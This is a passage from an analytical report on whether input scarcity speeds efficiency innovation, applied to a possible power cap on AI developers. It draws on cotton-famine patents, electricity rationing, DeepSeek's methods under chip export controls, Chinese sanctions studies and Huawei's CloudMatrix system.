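Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, uses this episode to test how inventors respond when an important input suddenly becomes scarce. It is a cleaner test than the oil shocks because the shortage was large and came from outside the industry, and the British government hardly intervened. The 2014 version of *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* lists the three types of machine that mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen the cotton and beat out the dirt;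 and carding machines, which clean it further. Hanlon compared patents for these machines with patents for all other cotton-spinning technology.

Inventors patented simple improvements within the first year of the war and more advanced machines later. Patenting for the three types of machine peaked three years into the war and stayed high for one or two years after it ended. Dobson & Barlow, one of the largest machine makers, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868, so at least some of the patents seem to have led to better machines.

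The inventors worked on using the cotton they could still get rather than on using less of the cotton that had become scarce. This agrees with the substitution condition if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of cotton is above one. The economist Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated it at 1.96. Hanlon's estimates are above 5.5, but they are imprecise because they rest on few observations.

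Prices offer some further support. At first, Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton, as one would expect when mills have to switch to the worse variety. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874 even though Indian cotton was much more plentiful than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but these supplies were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low. Hanlon concludes that the new machines had made Indian cotton more valuable. The timing is a little awkward because the recovery began well over a year before patenting peaked, so the simple early improvements would have to account for a good part of the recovery.

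A power shortage would resemble the cotton shortage if developers had a second-rate substitute for the electricity they wanted. If a site could get plenty of power at night but little during the day, its engineers might focus on training software that can stop and restart without losing work. This could relieve the shortage very effectively without making any operation more efficient. If all power were capped at all hours, developers would have no substitute comparable to Indian cotton, apart from the limited scope to use more chips at lower speeds.

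### Rationed electricity in China and India

Factories that cannot get enough electricity are the closest match to an AI developer under a power cap. Fisher-Vanden, Mansur and Wang (2015), in *Electricity Shortages and Firm Productivity*, studied energy-intensive Chinese firms between 1999 and 2004, when parts of the country had severe shortages. They examined how firms' spending on different inputs changed as electricity became scarcer in the firms' regions.

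The firms used less energy and more materials, probably because they bought parts and semi-finished goods that they had previously made themselves. The study found no sign that they generated more of their own electricity. Buying in was expensive, and unit production costs rose by about 8%, but it allowed the firms to avoid large productivity losses.

Indian factories relied more on generators. Economic growth increases both factory output and the demand for power, so *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) isolates the effect of shortages by using changes in the water available to hydroelectric dams, which alter the supply of electricity for reasons unrelated to the factories. It estimates that the average level of shortages reduced the average plant's revenue by 5–10%. Productivity fell by much less, because a plant can usually store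 its materials during a power cut and use them later. Shortages harmed plants without generators more, and small plants were at a disadvantage because larger generators cost less per unit of power.

Neither study measured invention, because the data covered inputs, costs and output but not patents or research projects. Lower electricity use per unit of output wouldn't prove that a firm had invented anything either. When a Chinese factory buys a part that it used to make, its own electricity use falls, but the supplier now uses electricity to make the part. The studies therefore leave open whether the shortages led to any new technology, though they do show that firms had ways to cope without it.

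AI developers have similar options. They can rent computers from a company with spare power, generate electricity on site, or drop the services that earn the least per joule. But a binding cap would rule out generators, and if it applied to every developer, renting wouldn't help the industry as a whole, because the rented computers would draw on the same limited supply. Developers would then have to cut output, slow their chips or find better methods. The Chinese and Indian factories had easier alternatives, so a binding cap would probably put more pressure on firms to invent than those shortages did.

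A developer also can't store its inputs as well as an Indian factory can. Cloth left for a week during a power shortage keeps about the same value, but an idle GPU loses value as newer chips arrive. A developer that bought its chips before the cap would therefore have a stronger reason to act quickly.

### How long invention took

The studies measure different delays, and some of them end well before anyone used the invention.

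| Case | What the lag covers | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US energy patents (Popp) | Price rise to patent application | Half of the response in about 3.7 years |
| Home appliances (Newell and colleagues) | Price rise to more efficient models on sale | Up to 1 year for central air conditioners, 3 for water heaters and 5 for room air conditioners |
| Cotton machinery (Hanlon) | Start of the war to patents | Simple improvements in the first year, peak after three |
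| US economy (Hassler and colleagues) | Oil shock to faster growth in energy saving | Break around 1973, no lag estimated |
| Chinese and Indian factories | Shortage to invention | Not measured |

These lags are very long for AI. If the power used for frontier training doubles every year, it grows 13-fold in 3.7 years. Over the same period, an improvement of 40% a year would make chips about 3.5 times as energy-efficient even without scarcity. Google's 33-fold cut in energy per prompt took one year. If the AI industry responded as slowly as energy inventors did in the 1970s, it would replace most of its models and many of its chips before half of the response had occurred.

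A temporary shortage, such as the months of delay Epoch AI expects in the United States, might end before invention could do much to ease it. Even Lancashire's machine makers, who were unusually quick, produced only simple improvements in the first year.

There are reasons to expect AI labs to respond faster. Part of the lag in Popp's estimates may be the time inventors took to believe that high prices would last. If a government announced a ten-year cap, a lab would know on the first day that efficiency research was worth starting. Manufacturers also needed time to retool. Newell and colleagues cite a government estimate of one and a half to two years for major changes to a single appliance model, and longer for a whole product line. A change to training code needs no new tools, and a lab can test many versions of it in the time a manufacturer takes to build one prototype.

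### Factories that buy machines and labs that design methods

A new technology saves much energy only after somebody has the idea, a company turns it into a product, and users adopt it. The factories in the electricity studies were mostly users. A Chinese factory that wanted a more efficient furnace had to wait for a furnace maker to design one, and the factory's shortage gave the furnace maker little reason to do so if it sold most of its products in places with plenty of power.

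British cotton mills also bought their machines, but many of their suppliers were British firms whose customers had all lost American cotton at the same time. A maker of carding machines could expect to sell an improved model to much of the industry, which may partly explain why invention responded so quickly. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on every large developer. A cap on only one would leave that developer in much the same position as the Chinese factory, at least for hardware.

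For algorithms, the lab goes through all three stages itself. Its researchers find a method, its engineers build it into the training or inference software, and the lab can run it on all its machines without waiting for old equipment to wear out. Because the lab itself is short of power, its researchers don't have to guess what a customer would pay for the saving. The lags for air conditioners and gins are therefore a more plausible guide to chips than to algorithms.

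A Lancashire engineer could test a new gin without using any of the scarce American cotton, but an electricity shortage would make an AI lab's efficiency research harder, because researchers usually need computing power, and therefore electricity, to find out whether a new training method works.

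## DeepSeek's work on restricted chips

In October 2022, the United States imposed export controls on the most advanced AI chips sold to China, and it tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Chinese AI developers have therefore spent several years short of an input that money alone can't easily buy. This makes them a better comparison for a developer under a power cap than the mills and factories in the previous section. The best documented of them is DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023 and which publishes long technical reports on its models.

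### Slower links and fewer chips

NVIDIA made the H800 as a version of its H100 chip that complied with the first US export controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek researchers, lists two differences between the chips. The H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI, and its NVLink connections to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. It matches the H100 in other arithmetic and in memory. In October 2023, the US government banned sales of the H800 to China as well.

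DeepSeek was also short of chips. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" left them with just over 2,000. A chip shortage resembles a power cap because both limit total computing. Slow links are a different problem because a developer's existing chips spend time waiting for data.

The H800's 400 GB/s bandwidth counts traffic in both directions, so each chip can send about 200 GB/s to others in the same server, or 160 in practice. Data going to another server travels over a separate network at about 40 GB/s per chip. Much of DeepSeek's engineering is meant to keep traffic off that slower network, or to keep the chips computing while data crosses it.

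### Compressing the model's memory of a text

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each one from the tokens before it. The system stores a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. With a long text, the cache takes up a lot of the chip's memory, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

In DeepSeek-V2 (2024), the company introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token and rebuilds the keys and values when it needs them:

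```
stored summary   c = W_down x h
keys             k = W_key x c
values           v = W_value x c
```

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the three W matrices are learned in training. The cache holds only c and a small extra key that records the token's position. DeepSeek-V3, which followed in December 2024, needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama.

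Zhao and colleagues blame this shortage of memory on a mismatch that affects every developer, with models' memory needs growing by more than 1000% a year and the capacity of fast memory by less than 50%. The export controls did not create the shortage, since the H800 has as much memory as the H100.

### Fewer operations and more traffic

The mixture-of-experts design saves the most computing. Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 contains 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. Each token goes to only eight of the 256, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for the much smaller Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama. V3 is nearly three times the size of V2 but needs only 1.6 times as many operations per token.

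The drawback is that the experts are on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layout with each layer's experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. A token's eight experts could all be in different servers, so the token might have to cross the slow network eight times.

To suit the hardware, DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case network traffic, but the model can't use all eight of a token's preferred experts when they are in more than four servers. DeepSeek accepted this loss of flexibility to save time on the network.

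Even with this limit, communication between servers took about as long as computation, so a chip that did one and then the other would spend half its time waiting. Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a piece of forward work with a piece of backward work, so the chip can compute one while it sends data for the other. A step that needs one second of computing and one second of communication then takes about one second instead of two. To do this, the system has to keep two copies of the parameters.

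On the H800, traffic between chips has to be managed by processor units that would otherwise do the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the chip's 132 units (about 15%) for this work and wrote custom low-level instructions so that they would interfere less with the rest. Zhao and colleagues want chip designers to add dedicated communication hardware so that developers no longer need to do this. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism during training, a common method that splits each calculation across several chips, because it works badly with slow NVLink.

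### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers at the time trained models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's arithmetic, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory for each number. Using 8-bit numbers also halves the data sent when the model routes tokens to its experts.

An 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can cause all the others to be rounded crudely. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) its own scale, which confines this rounding problem to the group containing the large number. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with limited precision, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek addressed this by moving the partial sums to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 elements. In trial runs, the training loss, a measure of the model's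 prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

NVIDIA's own software already supported 8-bit training, and the H100 has the same 8-bit hardware. American developers could therefore have used 8-bit training too, and any developer that pays for chips by the hour would gain from it.

### What the 2.788 million hours leave out

Training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. The main stage took 2.664 million of those, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure, which became famous as the cost of V3, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes researchers' salaries, since it counts only GPU rental.

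Some of the missing experiments were large. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. Based on the operation counts above, the two runs in this single test took about 8% as many operations as V3's main training stage.

The reported GPU hours look plausible. To train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in the hours reported for the main stage, each chip would have to perform about 386 trillion operations per second, and Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's design and predicts 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported figure. This suggests that DeepSeek didn't hide a much larger final run. It isn't evidence that the design was unusually good, because the formulas use the design as an input.

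*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, close to V3's total, but Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token, so V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek's work on slow links and 8-bit arithmetic only had to bring its chips up to roughly the speed of Meta's, and it seems to have made them slightly faster.

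### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek's later work has concentrated on long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds a small component called an indexer, which scores all the earlier tokens and picks 2,048 of them. The main model then uses only those, which at the end of a 128,000-token text are 1.6% of the earlier tokens. The indexer's own computation still grows with the square of the length, but each comparison takes much less computation.

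DeepSeek added this to an existing model by training the model further on about 946 billion tokens, roughly 6% as many as V3's main training used. The new model performed about as well as the old one in DeepSeek's tests, and users of a public comparison site rated the two nearly the same.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also shortens the list that the model searches. Some layers merge every few tokens into one cache entry and select the most relevant entries. Others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

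V4 drops the rule that limited each token to four servers. It splits the experts into small groups, or waves, and computes one wave while it transfers tokens for the next. Communication now takes less time than computation, so slower links no longer reduce the model's speed. DeepSeek reports that inference runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a strong baseline that doesn't combine communication and computation, and it tested the method on both NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend chips. It advises chip designers to stop increasing link speed once communication can finish during computation.

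In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of its predecessor's. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer, which suits AI agents because they read far more than they write. Lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the operations needed to write each token by only about a quarter. The paper describes computing, storage and data transfer together as the main obstacle to cheaper service, a problem for any company that runs agents.

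### Did the controls cause these gains?

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If he is right, DeepSeek would have gained a lot from extra chips, much as a lab under a binding electricity cap would gain from extra power. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation" and suggests that the controls may have accelerated China's progress. But it doesn't compare DeepSeek with similar labs that had plenty of chips, so it can't show that DeepSeek would have been less inventive without the controls.

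Some of DeepSeek's methods match the H800's weaknesses, which is better evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe the four-server rule, the overlap of communication with computation and the avoidance of tensor parallelism as ways to cope with the chip's limited links. With H100s, DeepSeek would have had less reason to develop them, although the network between servers would still have been slower than NVLink. Latent attention, mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training match the controls less closely. They save memory or operations, which every lab wants, and much of the groundwork came from companies with unrestricted access to chips. For instance, Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts system by 2021.

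Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put more emphasis, relative to American research, on topics such as model compression and efficient inference. This is the direction that induced innovation predicts. However, it is a correlation, and some of it could reflect American companies publishing less of their efficiency work as AI became more valuable. Like Popp's patent shares, the figures measure the direction of research rather than its pace.

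A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek's people already cared about efficiency. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that High-Flyer pursued computing efficiency before the controls. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of the cost-saving approach behind Fire-Flyer, an earlier computing cluster. They also write that the enormous cost of large clusters shuts out smaller teams, which is somewhat at odds with Liang's remark about money. The controls may still have strengthened DeepSeek's existing interest in efficiency. As with the inventors Dugoua and Gerarden studied, a shortage may mainly spur people who already work on efficiency, as some at DeepSeek did.

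Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model trained a year after its rivals should cost about a quarter as much. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he is not a neutral judge, but his argument is reasonable. However, it depends on which model V3 is compared with. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, and a fourfold annual trend would explain less than a twofold difference over that period, while the actual difference in GPU hours was 11-fold. But Meta had chosen not to use a mixture-of-experts design, so Llama was a poor example of how cheaply an American lab could train a model.

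American labs also kept improving their efficiency without a comparable shortage. Google's 33-fold cut in energy per prompt is one example, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* provides another. On a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, it reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 83.3% with about 18,000 tokens per answer, while V3.2 scored 78.3% with 27,000. A variant of V3.2 that reasons at greater length scored 84.5% but needed 45,000. These results show that DeepSeek had no general lead in getting answers from few tokens. They aren't a full comparison of efficiency, because Google doesn't publish Gemini's size and each Gemini token may take more operations.

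DeepSeek's efficiency hasn't made up for its shortage of chips. In late 2025, the company wrote that the gap between the best closed models and open ones like its own seemed to be widening, partly because open developers used too little computing power in the later stages of training. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its model trails the best closed ones in reasoning by roughly three to six months.

The evidence suggests that the controls influenced the direction of DeepSeek's research, especially its work on communication between chips. There is much less reason to think they sped up efficiency research as a whole.

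### Tencent, a richer lab under the same rules

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, had far more money than DeepSeek and had bought a large stock of chips, but it still made some similar choices. In 2024, it announced a new version of its data-centre network, Xingmai, and claimed that the upgrade made communication 60% more efficient and the training of large models 20% more efficient. Its Hunyuan-Large model, from the same year, used a mixture-of-experts design with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active at a time. Tencent shrank the model's cache by having neighbouring layers share keys and values, instead of using DeepSeek's latent attention.

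In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. He said Tencent got good results from smaller clusters than American companies thought necessary, and that it was using software improvements and smaller models to get more from its chips when serving customers.

Two labs with very different budgets therefore economised in similar ways, so DeepSeek's methods are less likely to have been peculiar to one company. But Lau's remarks suggest that Tencent was not immediately short of training chips, so the controls may not explain its choices. American developers were also building mixture-of-experts models and better networks. The 20% gain in training is small compared with the savings possible from a different model design.

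It is also unclear how tight the limits were. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes DeepSeek's methods as compensating for the H800's slow links, but notes that companies in a restricted country can rent GPUs in data centres abroad. Brookings also mentions a thriving black market.

### A comparison that could settle it

To find out whether scarcity sped up efficiency research, one would measure how quickly several labs reduced the operations they needed to reach a fixed level of performance, both before and after the controls. The labs would need similar budgets and staff, and only some of them should have lost access to chips. The effect of the controls is then

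```
effect = (restricted labs' pace after / their pace before)

         / (unrestricted labs' pace after / their pace before)
```

Suppose that before the controls, both groups of labs each year halved the number of operations they needed. Afterwards, the restricted labs cut that number fourfold a year and the unrestricted labs threefold. The restricted labs' pace doubled, but the unrestricted labs' pace rose by half without any controls, so the controls account for a factor of 1.33 (2 ÷ 1.5).

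DeepSeek is a poor subject for this test because it didn't exist before the export controls of October 2022. Tencent did, but labs rarely publish enough to measure their pace of efficiency research. Methods also spread between labs. When an American lab adopts a technique from DeepSeek, for example, its own pace rises, and the comparison understates the effect of the controls.

The H800's design offers another way to test whether scarcity steers research. If it does, labs with H800s, which had slower links than H100s but the same memory, should have moved further ahead of labs with H100s in saving communication than in saving memory. DeepSeek's record doesn't fit this prediction neatly, since its most distinctive early method, latent attention, saves memory. A proper test would need many labs and would have to account for the chip shortage, which gave Chinese labs a reason to economize on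 every computing resource.

### Which methods would save electricity

DeepSeek's reports mostly give figures in operations, bytes and GPU hours, none of which converts directly into joules. The likely effects on electricity use still differ a lot.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Likely effect on electricity per result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture-of-experts | Operations | Large saving |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Memory, traffic and computing time | Clear saving, because the chip processes and moves fewer bits |
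| Sparse and compressed attention | Operations and memory on long texts | Large saving on long texts, small on short ones |
| Latent attention | Memory | Some saving when the model answers requests, because the chip reads less data |
| Routing to at most four servers | Network traffic | Small saving |
| Overlapping communication and computation | Waiting time | Some saving, because waiting chips still draw power |
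| Processor units reserved for communication | Waiting time | Adds some power use, but shortens the wait |

*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes between two of these methods, describing latent attention as a way to shrink the cache and V4's attention as a way to reduce both the cache and the operations per token. A smaller cache can save some electricity, but a developer short of power would value the cut in operations more.

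A power cap would change the value of overlap more than that of the other methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip draws 700 watts while it computes and 300 while it waits for the network, and that a training step needs one second of each. The step takes two seconds and uses 1,000 joules. If the chip computes and communicates at the same time, it might draw 750 watts for one second, using 750 joules. This doubles the output of a developer with a fixed number of chips, but a developer with a fixed power supply gets only 1.33 times the output, because each chip's average draw rises from 500 watts to 750 and the site can run only two-thirds as many chips.

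*DeepSeek-V4* reports a similar constraint inside the chip, which slows down to stay within its power limit when computation, memory and network all run at full load at once. DeepSeek asks hardware designers to allow more power for such workloads, but a developer with a capped electricity supply could use that extra power only by running fewer chips.

Some of the newer savings require extra computing. V4.1-Flash recalculates an approximation of part of its cache when a user returns to an earlier text, so that part doesn't have to be stored on disk. The recalculation is small and makes sense for a company short of storage. If electricity were scarce instead, the company might do better to buy more disks.

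## How Huawei and other Chinese suppliers replaced restricted goods

Economists have used an older set of export controls to make the kind of comparison that DeepSeek's record doesn't allow. In June 2007, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses, many of them machinery and electrical equipment. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this "China Rule" to estimate how Chinese firms' research changed after they lost access to foreign inputs.

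### The China Rule of 2007

The July 2006 draft rule listed 77 product groups. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military value, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 groups and restricted the other 59.

Liu and colleagues compare Chinese firms that had imported goods from any of the 59 groups before 2007 with firms that had imported goods only from the other 18. Both sets of firms bought goods that American officials had considered restricting, so the two sets were probably more alike than importers and ordinary manufacturers are. The estimated effect is the change at the first set minus the change at the second, in data through 2013.

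The rule caused a shortage. Affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so buying elsewhere made up for only part of the loss.

| Outcome after 2007 | Change relative to comparison firms |
| --- | --- |
| Importers' R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications, all subjects | +41.3% |
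| Importers' patents related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Importers' patents on other subjects | +41.6% |
| Importers' active inventors | +30.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' patents related to the restricted goods | +361% |
| Chinese suppliers' patents on other subjects | No significant change |

Unlike Popp's patent shares, these figures measure the amount of research as well as its direction. The importers invented more in many fields, while the Chinese suppliers of restricted goods concentrated on the goods their customers could no longer import. The share of importers doing any R&D rose sharply within two years, a faster response than that of energy inventors in the 1970s.

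The size of the effects is less certain. The percentages come from a transformation that keeps firms with no patents or R&D in the data, and such estimates can depend heavily on how many firms start from zero. This is also why the figure for all patents can be lower than the figures for both of its parts. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected importer with a very similar comparison firm, patenting still rose significantly but R&D spending did not.

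The suppliers' 361% increase in related patents started from a very low base. Each firm produced an extra 0.07 a year on average, which took the annual rate from about one patent for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available. A firm that won customers with a replacement it invented in 2010 would look like an established supplier in those invoices, which could inflate the estimate.

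The additional patents didn't fully make up for the lost goods. The importers' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents led to lasting gains in productivity.

A patent on a restricted machine is also more likely to help a firm make such machines than get by with fewer. Chinese suppliers could replace American goods with their own, but a developer under a binding power cap can't get more electricity from another supplier. The importers' patents on other subjects may be a closer parallel to a power cap, since some could describe ways to do without the restricted goods, but the data don't distinguish those from unrelated inventions.

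### Firms on the Entity List

Since 2018, the US government has made much more use of the Entity List, which names firms instead of goods. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled items to a listed firm, and officials usually start by presuming they will refuse it. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of Chinese firms on the list grew from 3 in 1997 to 345 in 2022.

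Cao and colleagues compared firms added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed somewhat more patents after listing, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year.

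*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no significant change in R&D spending among firms listed between 2018 and 2022. In its main estimates, the firms' total assets fell by about 6% and their government subsidies rose by about 23%. Firms that could still get some licences built up inventories, presumably in case the rules became stricter.

Other researchers have found that listing encourages innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that patents and R&D rose at listed firms between 2017 and 2022, especially where competition was intense. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that some earlier positive results came from measuring R&D as a share of total assets. If a firm spends 5 on R&D and its assets fall from 100 to 94, that share rises from 5% to 5.3% even though the firm does no more research.

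Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips, spent more on R&D after the US government added it to its Entity List in 2019, but figures that Hayakawa and Yang collected show no sign that the sanctions made this spending grow faster. It rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year, compared with about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018.

### Lost inputs, partners and customers

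The China Rule took goods away from firms but left most of their other business intact. The Entity List can also cut a firm off from its research partners. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms with American co-inventors worked with them much less afterwards, so some of those firms lost part of their ability to invent just as they gained a reason to. A power cap would similarly give an AI lab a reason to research efficiency while limiting the experiments it could run.

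A listed firm may lose customers as well as inputs. Huawei's phone business suffered when it lost access to Google's services. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* that Chinese firms more exposed to US import tariffs filed fewer patents. Acemoglu's market size effect predicts this, because tariffs reduce a firm's sales without taking away its inputs. Scarcity should encourage research most when the affected firms can still sell everything they make, as an AI developer with unmet demand could.

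The studies also differ in how they choose firms for comparison. American officials put firms on the Entity List partly because their technology looks threatening, so these firms might have developed differently from others even without being listed. Matching firms by their past patents or productivity reduces this problem but can't remove it. The 18 product groups dropped from the China Rule give a cleaner comparison, although officials didn't choose them at random either.

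The length of the follow-up may matter too. Hayakawa and Yang could follow firms for only about a year after the year of listing, compared with six years for the China Rule. Stockpiles and subsidies might let a firm get through that first year with little change to its research.

The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in Chinese technology fields that supplied knowledge to the sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found a surge among suppliers of restricted goods. Restrictions seem to stimulate firms most clearly when they can offer a replacement to customers who have lost their foreign source. Huawei, which is itself under sanctions, is such a supplier for AI chips.

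### CloudMatrix 384

In 2025, Huawei began selling a system that compensates for weak chips by using many of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a system with 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks and switches in another four. Each chip has roughly a third of the performance of one in NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 NVL72, but Huawei's system has more total computing power because it uses about five times as many chips.

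Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives SemiAnalysis's estimates for both systems. The first three rows below come from that article, and the last two are calculated by dividing those figures.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
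| Power for the whole system | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Operations per joule | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| System power per chip | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW |

Huawei's system has 1.7 times the computing speed of NVIDIA's and draws 3.9 times the power, so NVIDIA's performs 2.3 times as many operations per joule. Patel and colleagues put the power ratio at 4.1 and the efficiency gap at 2.5. Both sets of figures come from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't independent, and both use peak speeds, which AI systems rarely sustain.

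Software could narrow the gap in useful output. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei claims its software gets more tokens from each unit of computing capacity than SGLang, a widely used program, gets from NVIDIA's chips. Huawei would need to get about 2.3 times as many tokens per unit to match the GB200 system's output per joule.

Huawei's main technical achievement was connecting the chips. NVIDIA places its 72 chips close enough to connect them with copper cables. Huawei's chips are spread across several racks, too far apart for copper, so it used 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. This lets any chip exchange data with any other at high speed, but the transceivers add a lot to the system's power use.

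NVIDIA had announced a similar design in 2022, with 256 of its H100 chips joined by optical links. NVIDIA never put the system into production because, Patel and colleagues write, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because it couldn't get better chips. In Hicks's terms, much of CloudMatrix was a known method that a shortage made worth adopting, although Huawei still had to do difficult engineering to make it work.

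Huawei still depended on foreign suppliers for CloudMatrix. Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the processor dies for the 910C and the previous model, and that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, despite the sanctions. They also estimate that Huawei stockpiled enough foreign memory, mostly from Samsung, for 1.6 million 910C chips. Huawei's engineers made better use of the hardware they could get, but the company also dealt with the shortage partly by getting around the controls.

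### The electricity that made it practical

Patel and colleagues argue that China's AI developers are short of chips but not of power. They note that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has.

David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told *Fortune* that China's generating capacity has always exceeded its needs by at least 80–100%, compared with about 15% on American regional grids (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*). He said that China regards data centres as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply", and that it could run idle coal plants if demand outgrew new renewable power.

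Fishman's margin probably overstates how much power is available at any moment, because generating capacity includes solar panels that produce nothing at night. A national surplus also doesn't guarantee a grid connection at a particular site. Bob He, a Huawei executive quoted by the Telecoms Chamber, described energy supply as the ultimate limit on AI computing, though he was promoting the company's own way of measuring data-centre efficiency. Still, inefficient AI systems are much easier to run in a country with this much spare capacity than in a country with long queues for grid connections.

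The extra electricity is fairly cheap compared with the chips. NVIDIA systems with the same peak speed as one CloudMatrix would need about 242 kW, which is 317 kW less than Huawei's system uses. Supplying that extra power all year at Epoch AI's US electricity price would cost about $230,000, before cooling. In Epoch AI's cost model, an NVIDIA system of the same speed costs about $1.9 million a year apart from electricity. A developer that couldn't buy NVIDIA's chips would probably accept the larger electricity bill even at American prices, as long as it could get the power.

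Government money may also have helped. The increase that Hayakawa and Yang found covers subsidies of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the money, if any, paid for electricity or for data centres with Chinese chips.

Huawei put its research into making its weaker chips more useful, much as machine makers had adapted to inferior Indian cotton. Plentiful electricity made those chips a practical substitute for the restricted ones, and the chip shortage increased the electricity used per operation. DeepSeek, which doesn't make its own chips, responded to the same export controls mainly with software that needed fewer operations or wasted less time.

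### Fewer chips and better optics in 2026

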